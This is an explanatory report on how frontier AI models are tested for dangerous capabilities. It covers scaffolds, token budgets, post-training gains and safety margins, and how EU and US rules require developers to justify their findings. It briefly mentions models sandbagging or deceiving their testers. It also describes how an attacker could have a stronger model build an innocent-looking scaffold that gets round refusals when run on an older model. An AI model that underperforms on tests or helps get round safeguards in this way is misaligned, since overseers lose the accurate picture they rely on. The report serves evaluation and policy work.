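The system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet gives that model's score as 0.2386 and shows the older model's results in a chart. Anthropic says it used four modified tasks and that its scores are "not directly comparable" to METR's because of infrastructure differences. Stein-Perlman assumes that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker. These explanations could both be true, since infrastructure that prevents a model from doing its best also causes poor elicitation. But because Anthropic used modified tasks, the difference of 0.30 is not a clean measure of the gap.

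METR's set-up probably would not have changed Anthropic's decision about Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even doubling the model's score would have brought it only about halfway to an expert's score. The model also solved 23% of a set of difficult software tasks, well below Anthropic's threshold of 50%. RE-Bench has since become much less useful for ruling out dangerous ability. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded about 97% of the time on a pass-or-fail version of the benchmark's seven tasks, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench*.

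The scores developers report also depend on how many attempts the model gets. Stein-Perlman says Google DeepMind's score on its only AI research test rose from about 0.15 to 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts.

### Three scaffolds on the same questions

Starace (2026) compared scaffolds more systematically in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that may require searching the web or reading files. Starace ran five models with three scaffolds on 139 questions, with three attempts at each question.

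The simplest scaffold, ReAct, lets a model alternate between reasoning and using tools. A second makes it write a complete plan before it starts. The third, Planner-Actor-Rater, gives the model separate roles for planning the work, carrying it out and then reviewing the result.

An evaluator cannot assume that a scaffold that works well for one model will suit another. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with ReAct and 84% with Planner-Actor-Rater, while GPT-5.5's best and worst scores differed by only 6 points. The plan-first scaffold gave Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview its best score, 86%, but on the easier questions it cut the score of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, from 46% to 23%.

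The 28-point difference for Opus excludes runs affected by a software fault. It falls to 14 points if those runs count as failures. ReAct also had different tools from the other two scaffolds, including a web browser instead of a search tool. Those two scaffolds, which had the same tools, differ by about 1 point for Opus on the harder questions, but by 26 points for Haiku.

Starace concludes that the gap is not guaranteed to shrink as models improve. Among Anthropic's models, the evidence comes mainly from comparisons that changed both the scaffold and the tools. That makes the gap harder to explain, but evaluators still have to close it, because choosing tools is part of elicitation. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning to control costs, so even the highest scores may understate what the models can do.

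### Where the gap is small

On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its work, such as by running code or testing an exploit, and does little when feedback is weak or absent. The models may also have lacked the medical knowledge needed, or the grading model may not have detected improvements.

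Even on HealthBench, the plateau applies only when the whole budget goes to a single long run. Dividing the budget among ten separate runs raised the chance that at least one answer exceeded a set score from 50% to 78%. A user would have to recognise the best of the ten answers to benefit from this.

Many biological tests consist of expert questions, as HealthBench does, but their scores may not respond to larger budgets in the same way. Humanity's Last Exam also consists of expert questions, and larger budgets raised its scores by about 12 points. Developers therefore need to measure how scores change with budget on each test.

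Results on SWE-Bench Pro are more encouraging. Published tests already allow up to 16 million tokens, and nearly doubling that limit raised the score by only 0.3 points. With that scaffold, the usual budget was already enough to get most of the gain available from extra tokens.

### How to recognise a plateau

McFadyen and colleagues test for a plateau by comparing the score at the full token budget with the score at half of it. They divide the difference by log₁₀(2), about 0.30, to get the gain per tenfold increase in tokens. They count a gain below 1 point as a plateau, which means the last doubling added less than about 0.3 points. A model that rises from 40% at 25 million tokens to 42% at 50 million is gaining 6.6 points per tenfold increase, well above the 1-point cutoff.

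By this measure, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, and all ten were still improving on AISI's cybersecurity exercises at 50 million. On The Last Ones, three of five were still improving at 100 million. The other two had levelled off, Sonnet 4.5 apparently because it could get no further and Mythos Preview apparently because it had already completed most of the attack. Of these two plateaus, only Sonnet 4.5's, which came at a low score, could support a finding that the risk threshold has not been crossed.

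The average score can hide progress on the hardest tasks. In a set of 71 exercises, solving one more adds at most 1.4 points, even if that exercise is the closest to the harm the threshold describes. AISI is therefore working on minimum informative budgets, which it defines by checking whether more compute still increases a model's reach. McFadyen and colleagues measure reach as the share of tasks a model solves in at least two separate runs. If reach is still rising, a low score may mean only that the evaluators stopped too early.

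Without feedback, 92% of failed runs on SWE-Bench Pro ended because the model kept giving essentially the same answer. On TerminalBench, about a third of failed runs used up their tokens. A larger token budget might help those runs, but the ones that kept repeating an answer would probably need a fresh attempt or a different scaffold.

Irregular has proposed another way to choose a budget, based on cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten runs with a small budget cost a total of $10 and one succeeds. Ten runs with a medium budget cost $36 and six succeed, and ten with a large budget cost $70 and seven succeed. The cost per success is $10, then $6, then $10 again.

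AISI suggests finding the budget that minimizes this cost, to avoid paying for tokens that add little. That budget helps estimate what an attack would cost, but it could mislead a developer trying to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold. The medium budget misses the seventh success, and an attacker who needs to succeed only once may be willing to pay for it.

A developer can check for a plateau more directly by increasing the budget until the score stops rising, then trying more attempts and at least one other scaffold. If those don't raise the score much either, the developer has better evidence that the model is near its limit.

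For the longest tasks, raising the token budget until scores stop improving may become too expensive. On MirrorCode, a test from the research organisation Epoch AI in which models rebuild existing programs, a recent model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress that earlier models could not. AISI is trying to forecast such results from cheaper runs, but it still considers it an open question whether this is possible.

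## How much ability is added after the test

A correct "not crossed" finding can become wrong within months because people keep improving the model and the software around it. The developer may fine-tune the model further, connect it to new tools, or swap in a newer checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved later in training) without changing the model's name. Customers and outsiders write better scaffolds. If the weights are public or stolen, anyone with a copy can retrain the model.

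Cheaper computing has a similar effect because it lets more people afford large token budgets. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, who compared scaffolds in 2026, estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year. At that rate, an attack that needs $10,000 of computing now would need $100 of computing in two years. The cost of running the tested model itself may fall more slowly, because the estimate covers any model that reaches the same performance.

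When a model improves after a test, the test may have missed an ability the model already had, or later training may have added it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) separates training that makes a model more reliable at things it could already do from training that extends what it can do. A model that solves a hacking task in 2% of attempts will fail ten runs out of ten about 82% of the time. If fine-tuning later raises its rate to 40%, the model already had the ability and the test missed it. If the original rate was zero, the finding was correct at the time but no longer held after the fine-tuning. More runs would have helped in the first case, while in the second the developer needed a safety margin or a later test.

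### METR's experiment with GPT-4

METR made an early attempt to measure these gains in 2024. It ran versions of GPT-4 as agents on 195 tasks, such as repairing a faulty server, copying a simple web game and answering questions by browsing the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its score had stopped rising.

| Version of GPT-4 | Scaffold | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
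| Base model, before post-training | Basic: runs commands and Python code | 5% (± 2 points) |
| June 2023 release | Basic | 30% (± 6 points) |
| June 2023 release | METR's best: more tools, and eight candidate actions at each step | 38% (± 6 points) |

In the best scaffold, a second model trained on 8,947 human ratings chose among eight actions. The series of scaffolds represented about a year of METR's progress, but the last gain was not statistically significant. OpenAI's post-training had added about as much ability as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best agent.

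A developer that tested only the base model would have missed most of what GPT-4 could soon do. But once OpenAI had competently trained the model to follow instructions and use tools, METR could not easily make it much more capable. This suggests that a moderate margin may be enough for a model that has already had such training.

If the errors in the last two scores are independent, METR's scaffold added between zero and about 16 points. The real range is probably narrower because both agents attempted the same tasks. A developer that treated the gain as zero because it was not statistically significant would be misreading the result.

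METR gave reasons why its figures for the gain might be too high. It chose tasks whose difficulty was likely to show differences between these agents, and included some types of task only after a related agent had succeeded at a few of them. It also spent only a day or two on prompts for the base model, so the 5% was probably too low.

Other limitations suggest that METR's result understates how much ability can be added after the test. The tasks did not focus on dangerous abilities. OpenAI may have done less to improve the model in those areas, which would leave more room for easy gains. METR could fine-tune only through OpenAI's public service, without full access to the weights, and it did not try some obvious techniques, such as training the agent on human demonstrations. It expected that substantial improvement was still possible.

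Changing the scaffold can also make an agent worse. Two public agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct, did noticeably worse than METR's basic scaffold with the same model.

### Measuring gains in training compute

Eight points on METR's tasks cannot be compared directly with eight points on a biology test. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which the computing used to train the model would have to grow to improve the score as much as the enhancement does.

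If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the enhancement, and a model without it would need compute C′ to reach the same score, the gain is C′/C. For example, researchers taught a fairly small model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. On questions about facts, mathematics and dates, it outscored GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain was more than 20. It did not improve much at translation, even though one of its tools was a translator.

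| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a calculator, search engine and other tools | Over 20 on some benchmarks | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| Using a web browser | Over 13 on a question-answering benchmark | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompting the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times higher |
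| An agent that searches through possible actions | Over 10 on a coding benchmark | None | About 80 times higher |
| Choosing the best of 100 answers | Over 26 on a mathematics benchmark | 0.05% | About 200 times higher |

Most of the enhancements that Davidson and colleagues studied had gains above 5, and many had gains above 20. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* used similar figures when it suggested that policy may need to anticipate such gains.

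A gain in test score can be turned into a safety margin by converting it into training compute, as in this example from Davidson and colleagues. On a mathematics test, one model scored 52% and another, trained with about 200 times as much compute, scored 72%. A better way of checking answers added 8 points. They assume that each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, so they estimate that the better checking was equivalent to about 8 times as much training compute (200^(8/20)).

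The calculation also works in reverse. On this test, an enhancement with a gain of G should add

20 × log(G) / log(200) points.

A gain of 5 adds about 6 points, and a gain of 20 adds about 11. A developer that considers a score of 70% dangerous, and expects one fivefold enhancement before the next test, should therefore act at 64%. If it also expects a twentyfold enhancement and multiplies the two gains to get 100, the margin is 17 points and it should act at 53%. Davidson and colleagues suspect that enhancements for the same task have diminishing returns, so multiplying the gains probably makes the margin larger than necessary.

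Evaluators have to work out the margin separately for each test. If 200 times the compute had added 60 points instead of 20, a fivefold gain would have required a margin of 18 points.

Anthropic used a different kind of margin in 2023, according to Davidson and colleagues. It counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts, and it set the test threshold at passing half the tasks. A model could therefore reach the threshold with an average success rate of only 5%.

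These estimates are rough. Davidson and colleagues took their data from papers by other researchers, who may have chosen tests that made their methods look good. A high gain can also mean that more training compute does little for that test. Davidson and colleagues calculated a gain of 1.2 million for one pair of enhancements in mathematics by assuming a steady relationship between compute and score, and acknowledged that some of these estimates seemed implausibly high.

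The measure also works badly for agents. A model without tools cannot break into a server however much compute went into training it, so there is no C′ to calculate. Davidson and colleagues suggest comparing one agent scaffold with another instead, as most later research has done.

### What later research found

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports an informal estimate from Anthropic that these gains improve efficiency threefold per year. If that corresponds to a compute-equivalent gain of 3, it would add about 4 points a year on the mathematics test above. Eli and Joel, working with the risk-assessment organisation SaferAI, tried to estimate the trend from Davidson and colleagues' data but found the data insufficient.

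Recent comparisons of scaffolds seem to disagree. METR (2026) tested whether the coding products Claude Code and Codex would give models a longer time horizon than its own simpler scaffolds, and found no significant difference for Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5. Quadrupling the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code barely changed the result. METR was not very surprised, because people mostly use these products interactively. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering more help, even though there was no user to respond.

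*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* likewise reports that success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points between scaffolds with the same model, but tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. New releases of a scaffold do not reliably raise the success rate either. Vaughan (2026) describes a study of 35 successive releases of one coding scaffold, all run with the same model. The success rate varied between 23% and 39% with no significant upward trend, although a slow improvement could easily be missed with only 50 tasks.

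Gundlach and colleagues found larger effects in public results for 18 models. In some cases, replacing a general scaffold with one designed for the benchmark gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. On the GAIA benchmark, the same change helped some models and hurt others. The researchers did not have enough data over time to say whether scaffolds were improving.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. Replacing one well-made general scaffold with another usually changes the success rate only a little, but a scaffold built for a particular task can greatly change the success rate or the cost. An attacker has one task in mind, so a developer that bases its margin on general scaffolds may make it too small. Cost matters too, because an attacker who could afford one attempt can afford a hundred if the price falls a hundredfold.

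### Scaffolds built by stronger models

Writing a specialised scaffold used to take skilled people, which limited how many attackers could do it. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (Qian, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models could do the work by asking them to build scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini, a small model whose weights stayed the same.

The tasks were questions about what different people know, believe or want. Each builder model received 195 sample questions with answers, wrote a scaffold, checked its score and revised it, typically about five times. The researchers then tested the finished scaffold on the full set of 3,900 questions. Scores are averages across four benchmarks, and a perfect score is 1.

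| Set-up | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini with a simple prompt | 0.488 |
| The larger GPT-5.4 with a simple prompt | 0.619 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold it built itself | 0.681 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, average of all 57 scaffolds | 0.763 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the best scaffold, built by GPT-5.5 | 0.912 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with a scaffold designed by people | 0.939 |

All 57 scaffolds improved on the simple prompt, and the average scaffold raised the small model's score above that of a larger model in the same family. More capable models generally built better scaffolds. Those built by Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 0.711 at its lowest reasoning setting and 0.856 at its highest.

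A "not crossed" finding for an old model could therefore stop being valid when another company releases a model that builds better scaffolds, even though the old model hasn't changed. An attacker with access to the stronger model might use it directly. But if it refuses harmful requests, the attacker could ask it for an innocent-looking scaffold and run that scaffold with an older model that has fewer safeguards.

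There are several reasons not to apply the figures directly to dangerous abilities. The simple prompt was a weak baseline, so a well-elicited test would have captured some of the gain. Part of the gain also came from ordinary code that answered questions in place of the model. On one benchmark, the best scaffolds found rules that gave the right answer every time. Laboratory work offers far fewer such shortcuts, and an attacker may have no answer key for checking each version of a scaffold.

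Scaffolds from the same five builders raised GPT-5.4-mini's score by an average of 0.262, but raised the score of Gemini 3.5 Flash, the stronger model, by only 0.110. Gemini's scores fell slightly on two of the four benchmarks, where it already did well. A developer that finds a large gain with an old model should not assume that its newest one will gain as much.

In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) tested a very small model with public weights on a program containing nine planted security flaws. With a full set of tools, including hand-written patterns and a collection of exploits, the system found all nine. Without the handmade parts, the model found none that the researchers could confirm by crashing the program, and it correctly located only two in the code.

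Riegler and colleagues conclude that the ability belongs to the whole system, and that whoever builds the scaffold should have a duty to assess the system. That duty would cover changes the model's developer never sees. It would do little about attackers, who will not assess their own tools, so the developer still has to consider what others could build. The experiment also suggests that some systems would remain dangerous with almost any model in them, so restricting one model would offer little protection.

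### A newer checkpoint under the same name

A newer version of a model can perform better than the version that was tested. In April 2026, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the model had completed The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. The following month, AISI reported that a newer checkpoint had completed it in 6 of 10.

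Ten attempts are too few to show that the success rate had really doubled. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large more than a third of the time.

The second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, involves computers that control physical equipment. The April checkpoint could not complete it, but the newer one did in 3 of 10 attempts, the first time any model had succeeded. AISI had warned in April that the failure did not necessarily show a weakness in attacking industrial systems, because the model had got stuck in the office-network sections. A developer that had relied on this failure for a "not crossed" finding would have had to withdraw that finding about a month later.

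Both simulated networks lacked active defenders, so neither result shows that the model could attack a hardened system. But AISI concluded that capability can increase sharply without a new model release. A rule that requires tests only for newly named models would miss such an increase.

### Margins, new tests and monitoring

A developer can allow for future gains, test again later, or watch how people use the model. For example, a model might score 45% in January on a test where 70% counts as dangerous. If better scaffolds add 2 points a month and a new checkpoint adds 20 points in March, the model reaches 69% in March and 71% in April.

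A margin based on the monthly trend would allow 12 points for the next six months, so the developer would expect 57% in July and leave the lighter safeguards in place. Testing every six months would reveal the problem in July, three months late, whereas testing every new checkpoint would reveal the 69% in March, in time to act. But testing new checkpoints would not have helped if the 20 points had come from a scaffold that an outsider published.

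When METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for OpenAI, it aggressively extrapolated the growth in time horizons over the next six months and judged that further development would pose low risk if the trend held. It could not rule out a sudden break from the trend, such as one caused by a new algorithm.

Trends can change faster than developers update their margins. In November 2025, AISI estimated that cybersecurity time horizons were doubling every 8 months, but by February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months. That change raises the expected growth over six months from about 1.7 times to about 2.4 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. These figures compare successive models, so they are more useful for deciding when to test the next model than for estimating how much an existing one will improve.

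*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) estimates how well the best models with a given amount of training compute perform after post-training. If those models reach 60% on a test and a developer's model trained with the same amount of compute scores 48%, the developer should expect that known techniques could add about 12 points. Techniques not yet invented could add more.

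Testing after a capability gain makes better use of evaluators' time than testing on fixed dates, if the developer can detect the gain with little effort. The developer could run a short automated test after every change and repeat the full evaluation if the improvement matched what a fourfold increase in training compute would bring, or about 5 points on the mathematics test above. The short test has to use the latest scaffolds, or it will miss gains that come from outside the company. Full evaluations on fixed dates can catch gains that the short test misses.

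Current frameworks combine these triggers, but leave developers a lot of discretion:

- Anthropic has committed since version 3 of its policy to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, according to GovAI. This guarantees a new assessment by a certain date, though not necessarily new elicitation.
- OpenAI, as described earlier, ties new tests to changes in the model, its deployment or outside elicitation methods, not to fixed dates.
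- Another developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), says that the company "may" test more often or change its alert threshold if rapid progress makes its safety buffer inadequate.

The same assessment scored that third framework only 25% for explaining how it allows for post-training enhancements. It called for more detail on the enhancements used in testing and on the forecasts behind the buffer. Without that detail, an outsider cannot tell whether the buffer is large enough.

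Monitoring can reduce the margin a developer needs. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers examine what customers send to their models and what the models return, then restrict features or limit use if someone builds a dangerous enhancement. This can reveal a scaffold that no tester thought of. However, the developer may notice only after an attack has begun, and it cannot monitor a model running on someone else's computers.

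### Weights that a developer cannot recall

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer withdraw the model if a later test gives a bad result. The last test before release therefore has to allow for years of improvement by anyone who downloads the model. If enhancements kept adding a threefold gain each year, the total gain over three years would be 27-fold. On the mathematics test, that requires a margin of about 12 points, compared with 2 points for a developer that can test again and restrict the model in six months.

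Many people can afford such improvements. Davidson and colleagues cite an estimate of about $50 million for the computing used to train GPT-4. Fine-tuning usually costs less than 1% of the original training, or under $500,000 for GPT-4, and sometimes less than 0.01%, or $5,000.

Better scaffolds can make an open-weight model dangerous without any fine-tuning. Riegler and colleagues describe AgentFlow, another team's system that automatically redesigns the scaffold around a model. Using an open-weight model, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all of them. Two let an attacker escape the browser's protections. The system ran on 192 graphics processors for a week, which would cost about $65,000 at an assumed price of $2 per processor-hour.

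Before releasing weights, a developer should fine-tune the model on the dangerous task and test it with large token budgets and several specialised scaffolds, including some built by stronger models. Even these tests cannot cover methods that nobody has invented yet, so Clymer thought a negative result could support releasing the weights only if the model was very weak.

Eli and Joel argue that risk assessments should allow for later enhancements whether a model's weights are published, stolen or leaked. The margin for a closed model therefore depends partly on the developer's security. If thieves could plausibly take the weights, a plan to retest in six months and tighten the safeguards would not protect anyone from the stolen copy.

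## What laws and agreements require developers to show

In the European Union, the developer of an advanced model must justify its safety assessment to a regulator, which can test the model again. The American state laws mostly require developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In both places, developers choose their own capability thresholds.

### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", a risk that comes from the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely through the EU's market or society. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic calculations).

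A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model's specific characteristics make it an exception, according to *Article 52* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the classification stands, so doubt counts against the developer. But the classification only determines whether the extra duties apply, not whether the model has crossed one of the developer's own thresholds.

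Such disputes could become common. In a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led drafting of the EU's guidance assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. They also cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the line within a few years.

*Article 55*, reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, requires developers to evaluate these models with protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art". They must also document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. The article lists no dangerous abilities and sets no passing score, so it regulates how developers evaluate models more than what the results must be.

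### Thresholds under the Code of Practice

Developers can show that they meet these duties by following the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, and following it does not conclusively prove compliance. A developer that does not sign it must show the Commission that it has another adequate way to comply.

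Signatories must define measurable "risk tiers", which correspond to capability thresholds but may also reflect how a model tends to behave. The Code requires tiers for four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation of people. For each risk, at least one tier must be one that the model has not reached, so a full assessment contains at least four "not crossed" findings. If a model reaches the top tier, as Astra reached OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity, the signatory must define a higher one.

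A signatory may proceed only if it determines that the risks are acceptable. It can argue that the model is below a tier, or that the model is above it but has good enough safeguards. This resembles a safety case, except that nobody outside the company has to accept the argument before release.

### Elicitation and safety margins

Testers have to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of under-elicitation and sandbagging. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, better prompts, and changes to the scaffold, tools and computing budget. At a minimum, testers must:

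- match what the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario could elicit from the model; and
- match the conditions in which people will use the model, including the scaffolds and tools that customers already use with similar models, if the developer knows of them and cannot exclude a similar use.

The requirement to match the misuse actors is essentially Clymer's condition for a red team. It does not help with a misaligned model that acts on its own. For that risk, the Code relies on the more general duty to prevent models from deceiving their testers.

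The European Commission's Code does not specify how skilled or well funded the misuse actors are. For protecting model weights from theft, however, it describes a group comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals working for several months with up to €1 million. Over three months, such a group would put in roughly 600 working days. The Code considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations, and a team of five testers working for 20 days would put in 100. The testers would need their better access to match such a group.

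Under the Code, testers should also have the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model, and enough computing power for long runs and repeats. They also need engineers to find the software faults and refusals that artificially lower scores. METR would class these faults and refusals as spurious failures.

When signatories judge whether a risk is acceptable, they must include a safety margin that allows for improvements after the test, under-elicitation and safeguards that may fail. They should also consider how accurate similar past assessments were, so a company that had to withdraw earlier findings has reason to widen its margin.

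The Code sets no minimum margin, but a developer must explain its choice of margin to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises advanced models. The developer could defend a margin of only 5 points if it had good evidence that its tests missed little and that the model would not improve much.

### The report to the AI Office

Developers send the AI Office a Model Report by the time they put a model on the market. The report has to include:

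- a detailed justification for accepting the risks, with the safety margins and the foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- all test results relevant to understanding the risks, with an explanation of how testers elicited and scored the model's performance;
- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and more if the AI Office asks;
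- any available reports from outside evaluators, and a description of the access and resources they received; and
- a general account of how the developer intends to improve the model over the next six months.

These samples could expose a bad test, such as one in which the scaffold cut off working exploits, but five may be too few. If a fault spoiled one run in ten, there would be about a 59% chance (0.9^5) that none of the five samples would include it. The AI Office would need 29 samples to reduce that chance below 5%.

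The AI Office may also receive the evidence after release. If it believes a developer is acting in good faith, the developer can send the full report up to 15 business days late. An interim report must include the justification but not the detailed test results, so customers could be using the model for up to three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

Developers must update the report if further training, new tools or larger computing budgets materially change what the model can do, or if better evaluation methods show that the assessment was materially inaccurate. If they change the model deliberately, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. This requirement would apply to a much stronger checkpoint released under an old name. The public may see only a summary, from which the developer can remove commercially sensitive details.

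### When outsiders have to test the model

Signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test their models in addition to their own staff, but the Code allows two exceptions.

The first applies to a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone through the full assessment or been on the market before the Code appeared, and there must be no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. The new model's scores on a set of quick tests must be no higher than the reference model's, within a negligible margin. The developer must also have no reason to expect a new risk scenario or a material increase in risk.

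This exception relies on the kind of evidence that outside evaluators are supposed to check. If the quick tests elicit too little of the new model's capability, the model could score low enough to exempt the developer from the outside testing that might have revealed the problem. The Code calls for a wider margin where measurements are uncertain, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

The other exception is for developers that cannot find qualified evaluators despite an early search, such as a public call open for 20 business days. These developers must allow for the added uncertainty when they decide whether the risks are acceptable.

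After release, signatories must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards. Signatories cannot normally delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. The exception for similarly safe models applies here too.

Evaluators often get much less time than the Code recommends. According to NPR, OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test Astra before release, but SecureBio got four. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, they often need at least 20, the same figure as in the Code. The Code gives that figure as an example of suitable practice, so a shorter test does not by itself breach it. A developer would still have to explain how four days could support an important negative finding.

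### What the Commission can demand

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before 2 August 2025 into compliance. The August 2027 deadline applies to Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in May 2025.

The Commission can begin by requesting documents and information. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes this power as the foundation of enforcement, because the AI Office cannot assess compliance without reliable information about what models can do. The Office can also hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer about its internal testing before asking for access to the model.

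Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission's AI Office to evaluate a model itself if the information it has is not enough to assess compliance. The Office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel of independent experts.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for the same access that the developer's employees have, including the weights, the source code and the computers that run the model. The developer must ensure that technical limits do not materially interfere with the evaluation. An evaluator could therefore rerun a failed test with a larger token budget or a repaired scaffold.

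The Commission can also require the developer to switch off logging where this would protect the integrity or confidentiality of the evaluation, because the developer might otherwise learn which tests the Commission uses. When it appoints outside experts, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with this or any other developer over at least the previous 12 months.

Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules faces a fine of up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million limit applies to developers with a turnover below €500 million. The Commission can also fine a developer for refusing access or supplying misleading information.

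A developer has the burden of justifying its own assessment, but the Commission has to find a breach before it can fine the developer. A developer that tested carefully but missed a dangerous ability has not necessarily broken the law. The Commission could also fine a careless developer whose model was below the threshold. In urgent cases, it can keep a model off the market based on an initial finding that the developer broke the rules.

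In July 2026 the AI Office presented experts from 19 organisations with a proposed system for scoring the qualifications and independence of outside evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October, calls for evaluators to be free from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The scoring system could still change.

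### State laws in the United States

California, New York and Illinois have passed similar laws on frontier models. All three cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The heaviest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue. In *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine considers the laws similar enough to form a national standard in practice, since the major developers operate in all three states.

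California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they set and assess their capability thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* points out that neither law requires regular outside audits. The laws also do not require a regulator to agree that a model is below a threshold.

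Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Parts of the law take effect in January 2027, but the duties to have a framework and an annual independent audit begin a year later. The framework must cover subjects including the assessment of catastrophic risks, outside evaluations and the risks of using models inside the company, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

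A developer must publish a transparency report before deploying a new or substantially modified frontier model. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessment, its results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. The law encourages but does not require disclosures that meet or exceed industry best practice.

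The auditor has to determine whether the developer is following its framework, whether its internal controls work and whether there are material gaps. The developer then publishes a summary of the audit. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a change from asking companies to describe how they manage risk to asking them to show that their processes work. A process that works as described can still produce a wrong finding.

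Suppose a developer's framework treats a cybersecurity time horizon of 8 hours as dangerous and limits each test run to 2.5 million tokens. The model scores below 8 hours, so the developer reports that it has not crossed the threshold. With a larger token budget, the model would have scored well above 8 hours, as AISI estimates frontier models would.

An Illinois auditor could confirm that the developer had followed its framework exactly. The auditor might report the small budget as a material gap, but the auditor's listed tasks do not include rerunning the test. Under the EU's Code, the developer would have to justify the budget against what attackers could afford, which would be difficult if many could afford the larger budget. The Commission could repeat the test if it doubted the justification.

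### The White House accord and embedded evaluators

The United States has no comparable national duty. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia presented a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions and values. They also agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. NPR took the accord as a sign that the government did not plan to regulate for now.

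The word "or" lets a company choose an auditor instead of an evaluator. An evaluator might test the model, but an auditor might only compare the company's records with its promises. A company could therefore honour the pledge without letting anyone repeat the tests behind a "not crossed" finding.

Anthropic had announced a more extensive arrangement two weeks earlier. Staff from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company as evaluators, with access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's Sam Altman said he was interested in doing the same. Such access could let evaluators examine elicitation during testing. But Accenture also has a business relationship with another part of Anthropic to promote its AI tools to companies, and neither firm addressed the possible conflict of interest in its press release.

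The Commission can legally demand the kind of employee-level access that Anthropic granted voluntarily. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the law should require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be. Neither Illinois law nor the EU's Code fully does this. Illinois requires an audit, but the audit concerns compliance. The Code commits its signatories to outside testing, but developers can choose not to sign it.

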